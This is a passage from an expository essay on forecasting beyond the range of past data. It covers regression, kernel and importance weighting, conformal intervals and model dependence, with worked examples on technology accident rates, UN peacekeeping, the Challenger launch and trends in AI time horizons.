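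Statistical software often returns a forecast anyway. Fox (2019), in *isSingular for lm?*, a message to a mailing list for the statistical language R, quotes a test with ten random outcomes and a feature that is zero in all ten cases. R reports the feature's coefficient as NA, for "not available". According to R Documentation's *predict.lm*, R drops columns that add no information when it fits a model, and predictions make sense only for new cases in the same subspace as the old ones. The twelfth technology isn't in that subspace, because z never varied in the old cases. If the forecaster ignores this and uses the remaining coefficients, she gets 5.7 per cent again, as if she had set c to zero. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, does set c to zero, because any other value would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

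The same trouble arises when features in the past data duplicate one another, because the program then keeps only some of them. *Estimability Tools for Package Developers* fits one model twice in R, with its four features in opposite orders. For a new case where all four features are zero, one version predicts 5 and the other −19. The two versions agree on new cases for which the data determine the prediction.

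For the twelfth technology, the forecaster has to get c from somewhere other than the ten accident rates. If she thinks the new kind of failure adds between 0 and 30 percentage points to the regression's 5.7 per cent, her forecast runs from 5.7 to 35.7 per cent.

### Logistic models and trees

A straight line eventually gives impossible answers. The line for the ten technologies passes 100 per cent at a score of about 119. Logistic regression avoids this by using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bx)), which always lies between 0 and 1. As x grows, the forecast approaches 1 if b is positive and 0 if b is negative.

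Tree-based models instead group past cases by whether a feature is above or below some threshold, and forecast the average outcome of the target's group. The table compares the three models, using a tree that groups neighbouring technologies in pairs. The logistic model treats each accident rate as the share of uses that ended in a serious accident, and assumes the same number of uses for every technology.

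| Forecast accident rate (%) at a score of | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.7 | 9.8 | 18 | 35 | 51 |
| Logistic regression | 5.3 | 10.5 | 35 | 91 | over 99 |
| Tree with pairs of technologies | 6.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Within the range of the data, the three models' predictions differ by little more than a percentage point in these examples. At 60, the logistic model predicts an accident with a probability close to 100 per cent, although no technology on record had an accident rate above 10 per cent. The prediction is this high because the logistic formula approaches 100 per cent as the predictor increases whenever b is positive.

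The tree repeats the value at the edge because every score above its last threshold falls into the same group, here technologies 9 and 10. Random forests, which average many trees, do the same. Arbour and colleagues point out that the forests' weights are never negative, so their forecasts can't leave the range of past outcomes. This prevents absurdly high forecasts, but also correct ones above 10 per cent. Using the tree for the eleventh technology in effect means assuming that accident rates stop rising at the edge of the data, although they rose across almost the whole record.

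## What similarity weights do when no past case is similar

Similarity weighting gives the eleventh technology an accident rate of 9.9 per cent, close to the tree's 9 per cent, because almost all the weight goes to technology 10. Technology 10 is ten points from the eleventh and hardly resembles it, but the other nine technologies are even less similar.

### The kernel-weighted average

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) traces the standard formula to Nadaraya and Watson, who proposed it separately in 1964. It is the weighted average Σwy ÷ Σw, in which a function called a kernel turns each past case's distance d from the target into its weight w. The most familiar kernel is the Gaussian,

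w = exp(−d² ÷ 2h²),

where h, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls. With a bandwidth of 2, a past case with the same score as the target has a kernel weight of 1, a case two points away has 0.61, and a case six points away has 0.01.

Ideally, a forecaster would give little weight to past cases whose outcomes differ from the one she should expect for the target. She doesn't know what outcome to expect, so she gives little weight to distant cases instead. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* calls it a "hope" that nearby cases have similar outcomes.

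She can use the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², to summarise how evenly the weight is spread across the cases. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 to measure the precision lost through unequal weights, according to *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for astronomers. If past outcomes are independent, each with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)². A plain average of m cases has variance σ² ÷ m, and the effective sample size is the m that makes the two variances equal. It is 10 if all ten technologies have the same weight, and 1 if one technology has all the weight.

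The table shows what happens with a bandwidth of 2 as the target moves away from the data.

| Target's score | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of kernel weights | 4.96 | 3.01 | 0.058 | 0.000004 | about 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Technology 10's share of the weight | 2% | 33% | 76% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Effective sample size | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Forecast accident rate | 6.2% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 10.0% |

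For a target at 20, technology 10 has a kernel weight of 0.0000037 and technology 9 has 0.00000027. Both are negligible, but dividing the weights by their sum makes the shares add up to 1, and technology 10 gets 93 per cent because its weight is 14 times technology 9's. That ratio grows with distance, reaching about 2,000 for a target at 40. The forecast therefore looks increasingly settled even though there is less evidence for it. It also depends on a single technology. If technology 10 had an accident rate of 4 per cent instead of 10, the forecast for the eleventh would fall from 9.9 to 4.3 per cent.

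*Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same property. It proves that under a Gaussian kernel, the total weight of a distant group of cases relative to a nearby group shrinks exponentially with the gap between their squared distances. This keeps irrelevant cases out of the average when the nearby group behaves like the target. The eleventh technology has no such group, but the kernel still concentrates weight just as sharply on the least distant case.

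With many features, a few past cases can receive almost all the weight even when the target is ordinary. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (2024) finds that, when the number of features is very large, a great many past cases contribute to the average only if the bandwidth is above a threshold.

### Wider bandwidths and heavier tails

The forecaster can spread the weight by widening the bandwidth. For the target at 20, a bandwidth of 5 gives a forecast of 8.6 per cent and a bandwidth of 10 gives 7.0 per cent. As the bandwidth grows without limit, the forecast approaches 6.1 per cent, the plain average of all ten technologies. But even with a wide Gaussian kernel, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest technology once the target is far enough away. With a bandwidth of 10, technology 10 has over 99 per cent of the weight when the target's score reaches 500.

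A kernel with a heavier tail, such as w = 1 ÷ (1 + d² ÷ h²), has weights that fall so slowly with distance that two distant cases get nearly equal weights. The forecast therefore moves towards the overall average. With h = 2, it falls from 7.0 per cent at a score of 20 to 6.2 per cent at 100, even though accident rates rose with the score across almost the whole record.

The effective sample size is misleading here. For the heavy-tailed kernel it is 8.6 at a score of 20, higher than the Gaussian kernel's 6.9 in the middle of the data, because all ten technologies are about equally dissimilar to the new case and so share the weight almost evenly. A small sum of kernel weights before division is a better warning, but the final forecast doesn't show that sum.

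Some kernels give zero weight to cases beyond a fixed distance. A triangular kernel, for example, sets w = 1 − d ÷ h up to a distance of h and zero beyond it. If h is 2, it has no cases to average for any target above 12, and the formula returns 0 ÷ 0. A program that reported this error would be more useful than one that returned 9.9 per cent.

The historical data are little help in choosing among these kernels, because cross-validation can't test them at a distance of ten points from the nearest case. None of the kernels gives negative weights, so the forecast can't exceed 10 per cent whichever one is used. If the true rate is 18 per cent, the forecast will be at least 8 points too low.

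### Weighting for a population of targets

Importance weighting is for a forecaster with many targets whose features follow a different distribution from those of past cases. To make the past cases stand in for the targets, she weights each past case by the density ratio, which is the probability density of its features among the targets divided by their density among past cases.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a district where half the applicants are self-employed. In its files, 200 of 1,000 borrowers were self-employed and 30 of them defaulted, as did 50 of the other 800. Each self-employed borrower gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. The weighted default rate is 10.6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the files, and the effective sample size is 640. The forecast is right only if self-employed people in the new district default as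 often as those in the files (covariate shift).

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model's formula is wrong, because it makes the model fit well where the targets are. Equal weights are best when the formula is right. The density-ratio weights therefore protect against a wrong formula, but only where there are past cases to fit.

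Now suppose only 2 of the 1,000 borrowers in the files were self-employed. Each gets a weight of 250, a quarter of the total weight, so if one more of them had defaulted, the forecast would be 25 percentage points higher. The effective sample size is 8. If none were self-employed, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

The same thing happens more gradually with continuous features. If past cases follow a normal distribution and targets follow the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation, a thousand past cases are worth about 368 equally weighted ones. With a shift of two standard deviations, they are worth about 18. With a shift of three, the formula gives about 0.1, although no real set of weights can have an effective sample size below 1. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) object that the usual derivation of the formula for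 importance sampling involves too many assumptions for the formula to count as even a reasonable approximation.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about e^D past cases, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the target distribution differs from the past one. For two normal distributions with the same spread, D is half the square of the distance between their means in standard deviations. If past technologies' scores were normally distributed with the mean and spread of the ten on record, and future scores were normally distributed with the same spread and a mean of 20, the means would be 4.8 standard deviations apart. The forecaster would then need roughly 95,000 past technologies.

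Even this calculation puts a score of 20 within the support, because a normal distribution gives every range of scores a positive probability. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) states the condition behind the result, absolute continuity, which requires that any range of feature values with a positive probability among the targets also have a positive probability in the distribution that supplies the sample. If targets can fall outside that distribution's support, the condition fails, and no number of past cases is enough.

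### An interval that can be infinite

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a model to some of the past cases and records the size of its errors on the others. She adds one infinite error to stand for the target and, for a 90 per cent interval, takes a margin at least as large as 90 per cent of the errors on the list. With ten recorded errors, the infinite one is 1/11 of the list, or 9.1 per cent, so a 90 per cent interval is finite but a 95 per cent interval is infinite. The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the target could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between features and outcomes.

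*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) allows the target's inputs to come from a different distribution than those of past cases, as long as outcomes depend on inputs in the same way. Each past error gets a share of the total weight in proportion to its case's density ratio. An infinite error, which stands in for the target's unknown error, gets a share in proportion to the target's ratio. If that share is more than 10 per cent, the 90 per cent interval is infinite.

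One test of weighted prediction intervals used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with targets drawn so that two of the five features had shifted distributions. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained an average of 82.2 per cent of the shifted outcomes, and weighted intervals contained 90.8 per cent. Coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted intervals, by as much as expected from their smaller effective sample size. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives this relationship between effective sample size and variation in coverage mathematically. The test favoured weighting because the targets came from the same set of measurements as the past cases, which guaranteed some overlap.

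Tibshirani and colleagues also describe a version for targets near a chosen point, which uses kernel weights instead of density ratios. A target at that point has a kernel weight of 1, so its share of the total weight is 1 ÷ (S + 1), where S is the sum of the past cases' kernel weights. The weighted average divides by S, so its result doesn't show how small S is. The highest coverage that still gives a finite interval is S ÷ (S + 1). With a bandwidth of 2, this is 83 per cent at a score of 5.5, 75 per cent at 10, 5 per cent at 15 and 0.0004 per cent at 20.

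An infinite interval is less misleading than regression's 15 to 21 per cent. Because an accident rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, the forecaster can cut the interval down to that range. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that cutting an interval down to known limits preserves its coverage, though the result may be uninformative. Here the forecaster would report only that the accident rate is between 0 and 100 per cent, which she knew before she collected any data. That would warn someone who was about to rely on the data, but it wouldn't help anyone set an insurance premium.

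The warning also depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 10, the same method gives a finite interval at a score of 20 for any coverage up to 78 per cent. The guarantee doesn't apply to that interval, because it holds on average over targets drawn from the past distribution after reweighting by the kernel, and reweighting can't produce scores that the past process never could. A finite interval therefore doesn't show that the target is within the range of the past data.

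Even inside the support, the guarantee has two limitations. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that it holds on average over the sets of past cases the forecaster might have had, so the set she has may give too narrow an interval, and that it requires a known density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell past cases from targets. In about 2 per cent of cases, one of their classifiers gave a probability of 1 that the case was a target, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped the probability at 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. Any good classifier could tell a truly novel case from past ones, so its weight of 99 would come entirely from the choice of cap.

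### Working with little overlap

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the earlier theory assumes the density ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid these assumptions, usually by accepting some bias to make the weights more stable.

A forecaster can raise every density ratio to a power below 1, which pulls the weights towards equality. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things she doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how wrong her model is. In the example with two self-employed borrowers, taking square roots of the ratios raises the effective sample size from 8 to about 545. But those two borrowers then carry only 4 per cent of the weight, although they are supposed to represent half the applicants.

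Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, instead cap the ratio while estimating it. They also estimate how much of the target population the cap leaves out, and aim for slightly higher coverage to compensate. They prove that the number of past cases this requires depends on the cap, not on how extreme the true ratios are. A cap of 10 on the two self-employed borrowers would leave out (250 − 10) × 0.002, or 48 per cent, of the target population. A forecaster who wants 90 per cent coverage cannot make up for a loss that large by aiming higher, so the correction works only when the cap leaves out a small share of the target population.

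*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses weights of limited size that match the past cases' features to the targets' as closely as possible. It bounds the error in coverage by the remaining mismatch plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. For the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability, the second term is about 6.2 ÷ √(effective sample size), so reducing it to 10 percentage points takes nearly 3,900 effective cases. Real errors are often much smaller than such bounds, but with an effective sample size of 1.15 the bound is too loose to be informative.

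Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that, in tests on predicting molecular properties, their approach cut the gap between promised and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. Their method can also drop targets that have little support in the past data. The user decides in advance what fraction of targets to keep, and the coverage of this selective version applies only to those. This is practical for a chemist with thousands of candidate molecules, but a forecaster whose only target is the eleventh technology would have to drop the one case she was asked about.

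## Models that fit the past equally well and disagree beyond it

Regression gives an accident rate of 18 per cent for the eleventh technology, and similarity weighting gives 9.9 per cent. Choosing the model that best fits the ten past technologies works only if the models that fit well also give similar forecasts for the target, and far from the data they often don't. Model dependence is the difference between the forecasts of models that fit the past about equally well.

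### Three curves through ten technologies

A quadratic adds a multiple of x² to the formula for a straight line, so the curve can bend. For the ten technologies, least squares gives y = 1.12 + 1.04x − 0.019x². In an exponential, the accident rate grows by a fixed percentage with each point of score. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the ten rates gives growth of 17 per cent per point. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square of a curve's errors on the ten technologies, in percentage points.

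| Curve | Typical error | Forecast at 5 | At 10 | At 15 | At 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.63 | 5.7% | 9.8% | 14% | 18% | 35% |
| Quadratic | 0.62 | 5.8% | 9.6% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| Exponential | 0.94 | 5.1% | 11% | 25% | 55% | about 1,300% |

The line and the quadratic differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point at the ten recorded scores. At a score of 20 they differ by almost four points, and the quadratic's forecast falls outside the line's 95 per cent prediction interval of 15 to 21 per cent. The exponential fits somewhat worse, which is a reason to trust it less. But its typical error is only 0.3 points larger than the line's, while its forecast at 20 is 36 points higher.

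Like the straight line, the other two curves eventually give impossible rates. The exponential passes 100 per cent just before a score of 24. The quadratic peaks at about 15 per cent near a score of 27 and is negative beyond 56. A curve can't be used at scores where it gives impossible rates, but this doesn't show which curve is closest to the true rate at a score of 20.

### How far apart two models can be

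King and Zeng prove that there is an upper limit on how much two models can disagree, and that this limit rises with distance from the data. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two models' formulas, c the centre of the data, and d the distance from c to the target x₀. The proof assumes that the models give about the same forecast at c, and that the steepness of g₁ is at most L₁ and that of g₂ at most L₂ everywhere from the data to the target.

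The gap between the forecasts at the target can be written in three parts:

g₁(x₀) − g₂(x₀) = [g₁(x₀) − g₁(c)] − [g₂(x₀) − g₂(c)] + [g₁(c) − g₂(c)].

The first bracket is the change in the first model's forecast between the centre and the target. Its size cannot exceed L₁ × d, because the formula is never steeper than L₁. The second bracket cannot exceed L₂ × d for the same reason, and the third is about zero. The gap is largest if one forecast rises at its maximum rate while the other falls at its maximum rate, so it is at most about (L₁ + L₂) × d.

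For the line and the quadratic, the steepest slopes between scores of 1 and 20 are 0.83 and 1.00, which add up to 1.83. The eleventh technology is 14.5 points from the centre, so the ceiling on the gap is 1.83 × 14.5, or about 27 percentage points. The actual gap is 3.8 points. The ceiling is higher because it also covers curves that go in opposite directions, and these two both rise.

King and Zeng conclude that forecasts farther from the data are more likely to depend on the model, but the proof shows only that they can depend on it more. Two models may agree about a distant target and both be wrong. The limits L₁ and L₂ describe the formulas the forecaster chose to compare, and the true relation may be steeper than either. The proof does not cover formulas that jump from one value to another, such as the tree that groups technologies in pairs.

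Finding a model that fits the historical data better does not resolve the disagreement beyond it. King and Zeng point out that a formula applies to every value of x, but a forecaster can check it only in or near the data. They therefore call the search for a better model futile unless the forecaster also has better data, a better theory or a different question.

### One extra term in a study of peacekeeping

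Model dependence can reverse practical advice. In 2000, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis published a study of whether United Nations operations help build peace after civil wars. (Sambanis later co-wrote the objection that King and Zeng's tests are too strict.) Their data covered 124 civil wars since the Second World War. They were most interested in multidimensional operations, which also take on civilian work such as economic reconstruction and election oversight. There had been seven of these. In their logistic regression, such an operation multiplied the odds of success by 23, with the war's other features held constant.

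King and Zeng's *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) reanalysed the 122 wars in that regression. Estimating the effect requires comparing each war with an imagined version in which the UN did the opposite. None of the imagined wars fell inside the convex hull of the real ones, and on average only 1.3 per cent of the real wars lay within one geometric variability of an imagined one. For example, the parties had signed a peace treaty in every war that had a multidimensional operation, but in only about 20 per cent of the others.

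King and Zeng then added one term to the regression, the presence of an operation multiplied by the length of the war in months. Without this term, an operation multiplies the odds of success by 23 however long the war has lasted. Adding it changes the multiplier to about 2 for a one-year war and over 100 for a ten-year war.

The two versions fit the real wars almost equally well. Adding the new term raises the log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, only from −45.6 to −44.9, and the predicted chances of success differ markedly for just six wars. The term has a p-value of 0.001, which analysts would usually take as strong evidence for including it. But a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the two fits directly, gives a p-value of about 0.22, so standard tests lead to different conclusions about whether the term belongs in the model.

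For the imagined wars, the two models' predictions were almost unrelated. Where the original model gave a 50 per cent chance of success, the modified model gave anything from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. In the original model, an operation raises the chance of success most in the shortest wars, so the UN should give those the most attention, whereas in the modified model it hardly helps in short wars, so the UN should give them the least. King and Zeng don't prefer either model. They say that no theory in the original study or the wider literature rules out either one, and that the data are not enough to choose between them.

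### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas leaked past the seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The forecast for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (about 12°C).

Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints an account by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) of the discussion the night before the launch. Staff at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, looked at a plot of the seven earlier flights on which O-rings in the motors' joints had suffered heat damage. The points formed a U, with several damaged rings on both the coldest and the warmest of these flights, and the group concluded that there was no evidence of a temperature effect in the data. The plot left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident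 called this a mistake and concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between damage and low temperature.

As an illustration, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fits a logistic regression to all 23 earlier flights. At the leak-check pressure assumed for the launch, the log-odds that the main O-ring in a given joint will erode are 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives a probability of about 3 per cent at 70°F, 33 per cent at 53°F and 95 per cent at 31°F. The 90 per cent interval at 31°F runs from about 50 to 100 per cent.

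This interval, like the regression interval for the eleventh technology, assumes that the formula still holds at the target, which here is 22 degrees below the coldest launch on record. A curve that matched the logistic one down to 53°F and stayed flat below that would fit all 23 flights equally well but give a risk of 33 per cent at 31°F, well below the interval.

This disagreement had limited importance for the decision to launch, because both estimates implied that at least one of the shuttle's six joints would probably erode. If the joints erode independently, as the analysis assumes, a 33 per cent risk for each gives a 91 per cent chance that at least one will erode, and a 95 per cent risk makes this almost certain. The cold launch would have looked safer than the flight at 53°F only if the curve showed risk falling again at low temperatures. The engineers had a physical reason to reject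 such a curve, because O-rings harden in the cold and take longer to seal. A forecaster can therefore sometimes act on a conclusion that all the plausible models share, even if she can't rely on any model's exact figure.

The probability of losing the shuttle was harder to estimate. In the National Academies' scenario, the shuttle is lost only if the backup O-ring also fails, which had never happened. The analysis therefore leaves the probability of that last step as an unknown.

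### Growth that doubles and growth that levels off

Trends over time pose the same problem, because the target is later than all the data. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles at every step. A quantity that grows logistically from 1 begins in almost the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling, C. After n steps, it equals C ÷ (1 + (C − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ).

| Steps | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
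| Doubling | 1 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 250 | 929 | 7,662 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 31 | 204 | 506 | 970 |

After five steps, doubling and growth with a ceiling of 1,000 differ by only 3 per cent, which an observer could easily mistake for measurement error. After fifteen steps, doubling gives a figure 34 times larger. Knowing that growth must stop eventually doesn't help much. An observer with five steps of data can't tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000, but the two ceilings give forecasts for step fifteen that differ by a factor of eight.

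Forecasts of AI progress depend on which period the trend is fitted to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long skilled people need for the task. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. Over two years, these rates multiply the horizon by about 300, 48 and 13. If a system has a horizon of five hours now, systems two years later would handle tasks of about 37 working weeks at the fastest rate, six weeks at the middle rate and less than two weeks at the slowest.

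All three forecasts assume exponential growth and differ only in how much of the past the forecaster uses. Choosing how much to use is the reference class problem again. A recent window is more like the near future, but it contains fewer systems, and a short burst of progress can dominate it.

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. If she expects AI systems to speed up AI research, she might assume that each doubling will take 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from 131 days, the horizon would then grow about 210-fold in two years. If she expects money or computing power to run short, she might assume that each doubling will take 10 per cent longer, and the horizon would grow about 25-fold. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 1,310 days, so it can't hold indefinitely, but as with the ceiling in logistic growth, she can't infer from this when the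 trend will change.

### More data from the same range

A larger record may seem the obvious remedy. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on what it can achieve. A forecaster knows that one of two curves is the true one, and has n past cases whose outcomes scatter around it with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root mean square difference between the two curves over the range of the data. Whatever test she uses, for at least one of the curves her chance of identifying it correctly when it is the true one is no higher than

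Φ(√n × ε ÷ 2σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large numbers. Cross-validation and comparisons of fit count as tests here, provided that they use only data from the same range.

For the line and the quadratic, ε is 0.14 percentage points and σ is about 0.71. With ten cases the limit is 62 per cent, little better than a coin toss. It rises to 83 per cent with 100 cases and above 99 per cent with 1,000. More data can separate these two curves because they differ slightly within the range.

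If the line's rival is instead a curve that matches it up to a score of 10 and is flat afterwards, ε is zero and the limit is 50 per cent for any number of cases. A forecaster can construct such a rival to any curve that fits. More data from the same range can eliminate particular rivals, but some with different predictions for the target will always remain.

In a related argument, McCormick (2026) shows in *Position* that different scientific mechanisms can produce exactly the same distribution of observations, so even unlimited data of the same kind could not distinguish them. His example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul surroundings did predict disease, and sanitation often improved health, so for a long time the everyday evidence fitted both this theory and the germ theory. The germ theory became compelling when researchers found evidence that separated exposure to particular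 microbes from the foul surroundings that usually went with it. More outbreaks in places that were both foul and full of germs would not have had this effect.

Aguilar and colleagues recommend collecting cases just beyond the edge of the range, where rival curves begin to separate. At a score of 15, the line and the curve that flattens at 10 are 4.2 points apart. By their formula, one new technology there would be enough to identify the right curve more than 99 per cent of the time, assuming the same scatter as before. It would show whether results just beyond the data matched the forecaster's expectations, but it would not settle what happens at 20, because two curves can agree up to 15 and separate afterwards. Often the forecaster has no such case, because nobody has yet built a technology that scores 15.

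### Choosing the simpler model

Scientists often reply that they should prefer the simplest model that fits. For the ten technologies, this means choosing the line over the quadratic, which needs an extra coefficient and barely improves the fit. Simplicity also seems a good reason to reject the curve that suddenly flattens at 10, since the record shows no sign of a break there.

Within the range of the data, the case for simplicity is clear, because a model with too many coefficients fits accidents in the past cases and then predicts new ones badly. In cross-validation with one technology hidden at a time, the line's typical error is 0.79 percentage points and the quadratic's is 0.84. But a difference of 0.05 percentage points on technologies scoring from 1 to 10 is very little evidence about which curve is more accurate at a score of 20.

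The simpler model can also be the wrong one. Pure doubling is simpler than logistic growth because it has no ceiling. Someone observing bacteria in a dish who always chose the simpler formula would keep predicting doubling until the food began to run out. She would do better to choose the logistic formula, because she knows the dish is finite, even if the counts so far show no sign of it.

How a forecaster describes the data can affect which model counts as simpler. Aguilar and colleagues compare the curves x² and 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The first becomes a straight line if she takes logarithms of both x and y, and the second does if she takes the logarithm of y alone. In their test on noisy data from x², a straight line fitted to the logarithms of both variables had an average error of 1.0 per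 cent inside the range of the data and 3.2 per cent outside it. With the logarithm of y alone, the errors were 3.2 per cent and over 9,999 per cent. When the data came from 4^(x−1), using the logarithm of y alone did better. Nelson Goodman's riddle about which descriptions may be projected to new cases is a more general form of this problem.

In the same study, Aguilar and colleagues tested simplicity more directly with SINDy, a method that searches for an equation with few terms, chosen from a list that the user supplies. They fitted it to one full wave of a sine curve and used the resulting equation to predict the next wave. When they supplied the sine and cosine of x as inputs, the error was 0.0 per cent both inside and outside the range of the data. When they supplied only x, the error was still 0.0 per cent inside the range but over 9,999 per cent outside it. SINDy extrapolated accurately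 only when the researchers, who knew that the curve was a wave, included the right terms.

*From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan 2026) makes the strongest case for relying on simplicity. Rowan takes it as an empirical fact that the equations governing physical systems are simple and have few terms, and argues that models restricted to such equations can therefore predict beyond the conditions used to fit them. He writes mainly about solid and fluid mechanics and heat flow, mature fields in which conservation laws already limit the possible equations. He acknowledges that some equations may look simple partly because scientists prefer ones that are easier to work with.

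This defence of simplicity is itself an argument from past cases. Simple equations have worked for many physical systems, so the next physical system will probably follow one too. For a new beam or pipe, the reference class is large and the target resembles its members. A technology's accident rate also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and under which rules, and no conservation law applies to those. To rely on simplicity at a score of 20, the forecaster would need evidence that simple curves have stayed accurate beyond their data in cases like hers, and the ten technologies don't provide it.

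## Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

If the historical data can't show which curve is right at a score of 20, the forecaster can make a weaker assumption instead of choosing a curve. For example, a shopkeeper who assumes that ice-cream sales follow the same pattern every year can forecast next July's sales from past Julys, even though next July is outside the range of dates on record. Several newer methods use other assumptions, and each works up to some distance from the data.

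### A limit on steepness

Suppose the accident rate is 10 per cent at a score of 10 and changes by at most one percentage point per unit of score. The rate at a score of 20 must then be between 0 and 20 per cent. This range includes the estimates from regression (18 per cent) and similarity weighting (9.9 per cent) but excludes the estimate from the exponential curve (55 per cent).

The range widens as the limit rises. A limit of half a point per unit gives 5 to 15 per cent, and a limit of three points gives 0 to 40 per cent. King and Zeng's ceiling on the gap between two models also rises with the limit. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) puts the ceiling at 2Lδ for curves that agree on the data and are never steeper than L, where δ is the distance from the data. Here L is 1 and δ is 10, so the ceiling is 20 points.

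If the forecaster also assumes that accident rates never fall as scores rise, the range narrows to 10 to 20 per cent. Without the limit on steepness, this second assumption gives a range of 10 to 100 per cent. For an outcome with no maximum, it gives no upper limit.

A slope limit is most useful when it is based on something other than the historical record. A train that cannot exceed 200 kilometres an hour will be at most 400 kilometres from its current position in two hours, whatever its past route. Accident rates have no such constraint. Technologies might be manageable up to a score of 12 and fail constantly above it, and the data on the ten recorded technologies would be the same as if there were no such jump.

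### Taking the limit from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that slopes outside the data are no more extreme than those inside. With several features, they apply this assumption to the slope in every direction. To get an upper bound, the forecaster starts from a point on the curve within the data and draws a straight line to the target at the highest slope found in the data. The lowest slope gives a lower bound. Each starting point gives valid bounds, so she keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound.

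For the quadratic fitted to the ten technologies, the slope falls from 1.00 at a score of 1 to 0.66 at a score of 10. The best starting point is 10, where the curve is at 9.6 per cent. The bounds at 20 are therefore 9.6 + 10 × 0.66 and 9.6 + 10 × 1.00, or 16.2 and 19.6 per cent. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint, here 17.9 per cent, has the smallest worst-case mean squared error of any forecast under their assumption.

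But the quadratic gives 14.3 per cent at 20, which is outside these bounds, because it keeps flattening after 10 and the assumption rules out slopes below 0.66. The forecaster could instead assume that the rate at which the slope changes stays within its recorded range. A quadratic's slope changes at a constant rate, so both bounds would then be 14.3 per cent. The straight line's slope is 0.83 everywhere, so both bounds are 18.1 per cent. An exponential curve violates every version of the assumption, because its slope, the rate at which its slope changes and all higher-order rates of change keep growing beyond the data.

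Pfister and Bühlmann also propose an extrapolation score, which divides the gap between the bounds by the typical scatter of outcomes around the curve. They advise caution when the score exceeds 1. It is about 5.5 for the quadratic and 0 for the straight line, and by their definition 0 means there is no extrapolation. So the score does not measure the risk of having fitted the wrong curve.

The method is designed for flexible estimates and can work better with them than with fixed formulas. In one simulation, least squares fitted two data sets about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, although only one came from a straight line. For the other, the fitted line gave misleading predictions outside the range of the data. Intervals based on the bounds and a random forest stayed narrow for the linear data and widened for the nonlinear data. With ten technologies, however, a flexible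 method cannot estimate the slopes well, and the formula largely determines them.

### Noise that reveals the curve

Engression, a method proposed by Shen and Meinshausen, uses the spread of past outcomes as well as their average. For example, suppose a baker has never set his oven's dial above 200 degrees, but the oven often runs hotter or cooler than the dial shows. Some loaves will have baked at 210 degrees, and their color is evidence of how that temperature affects bread.

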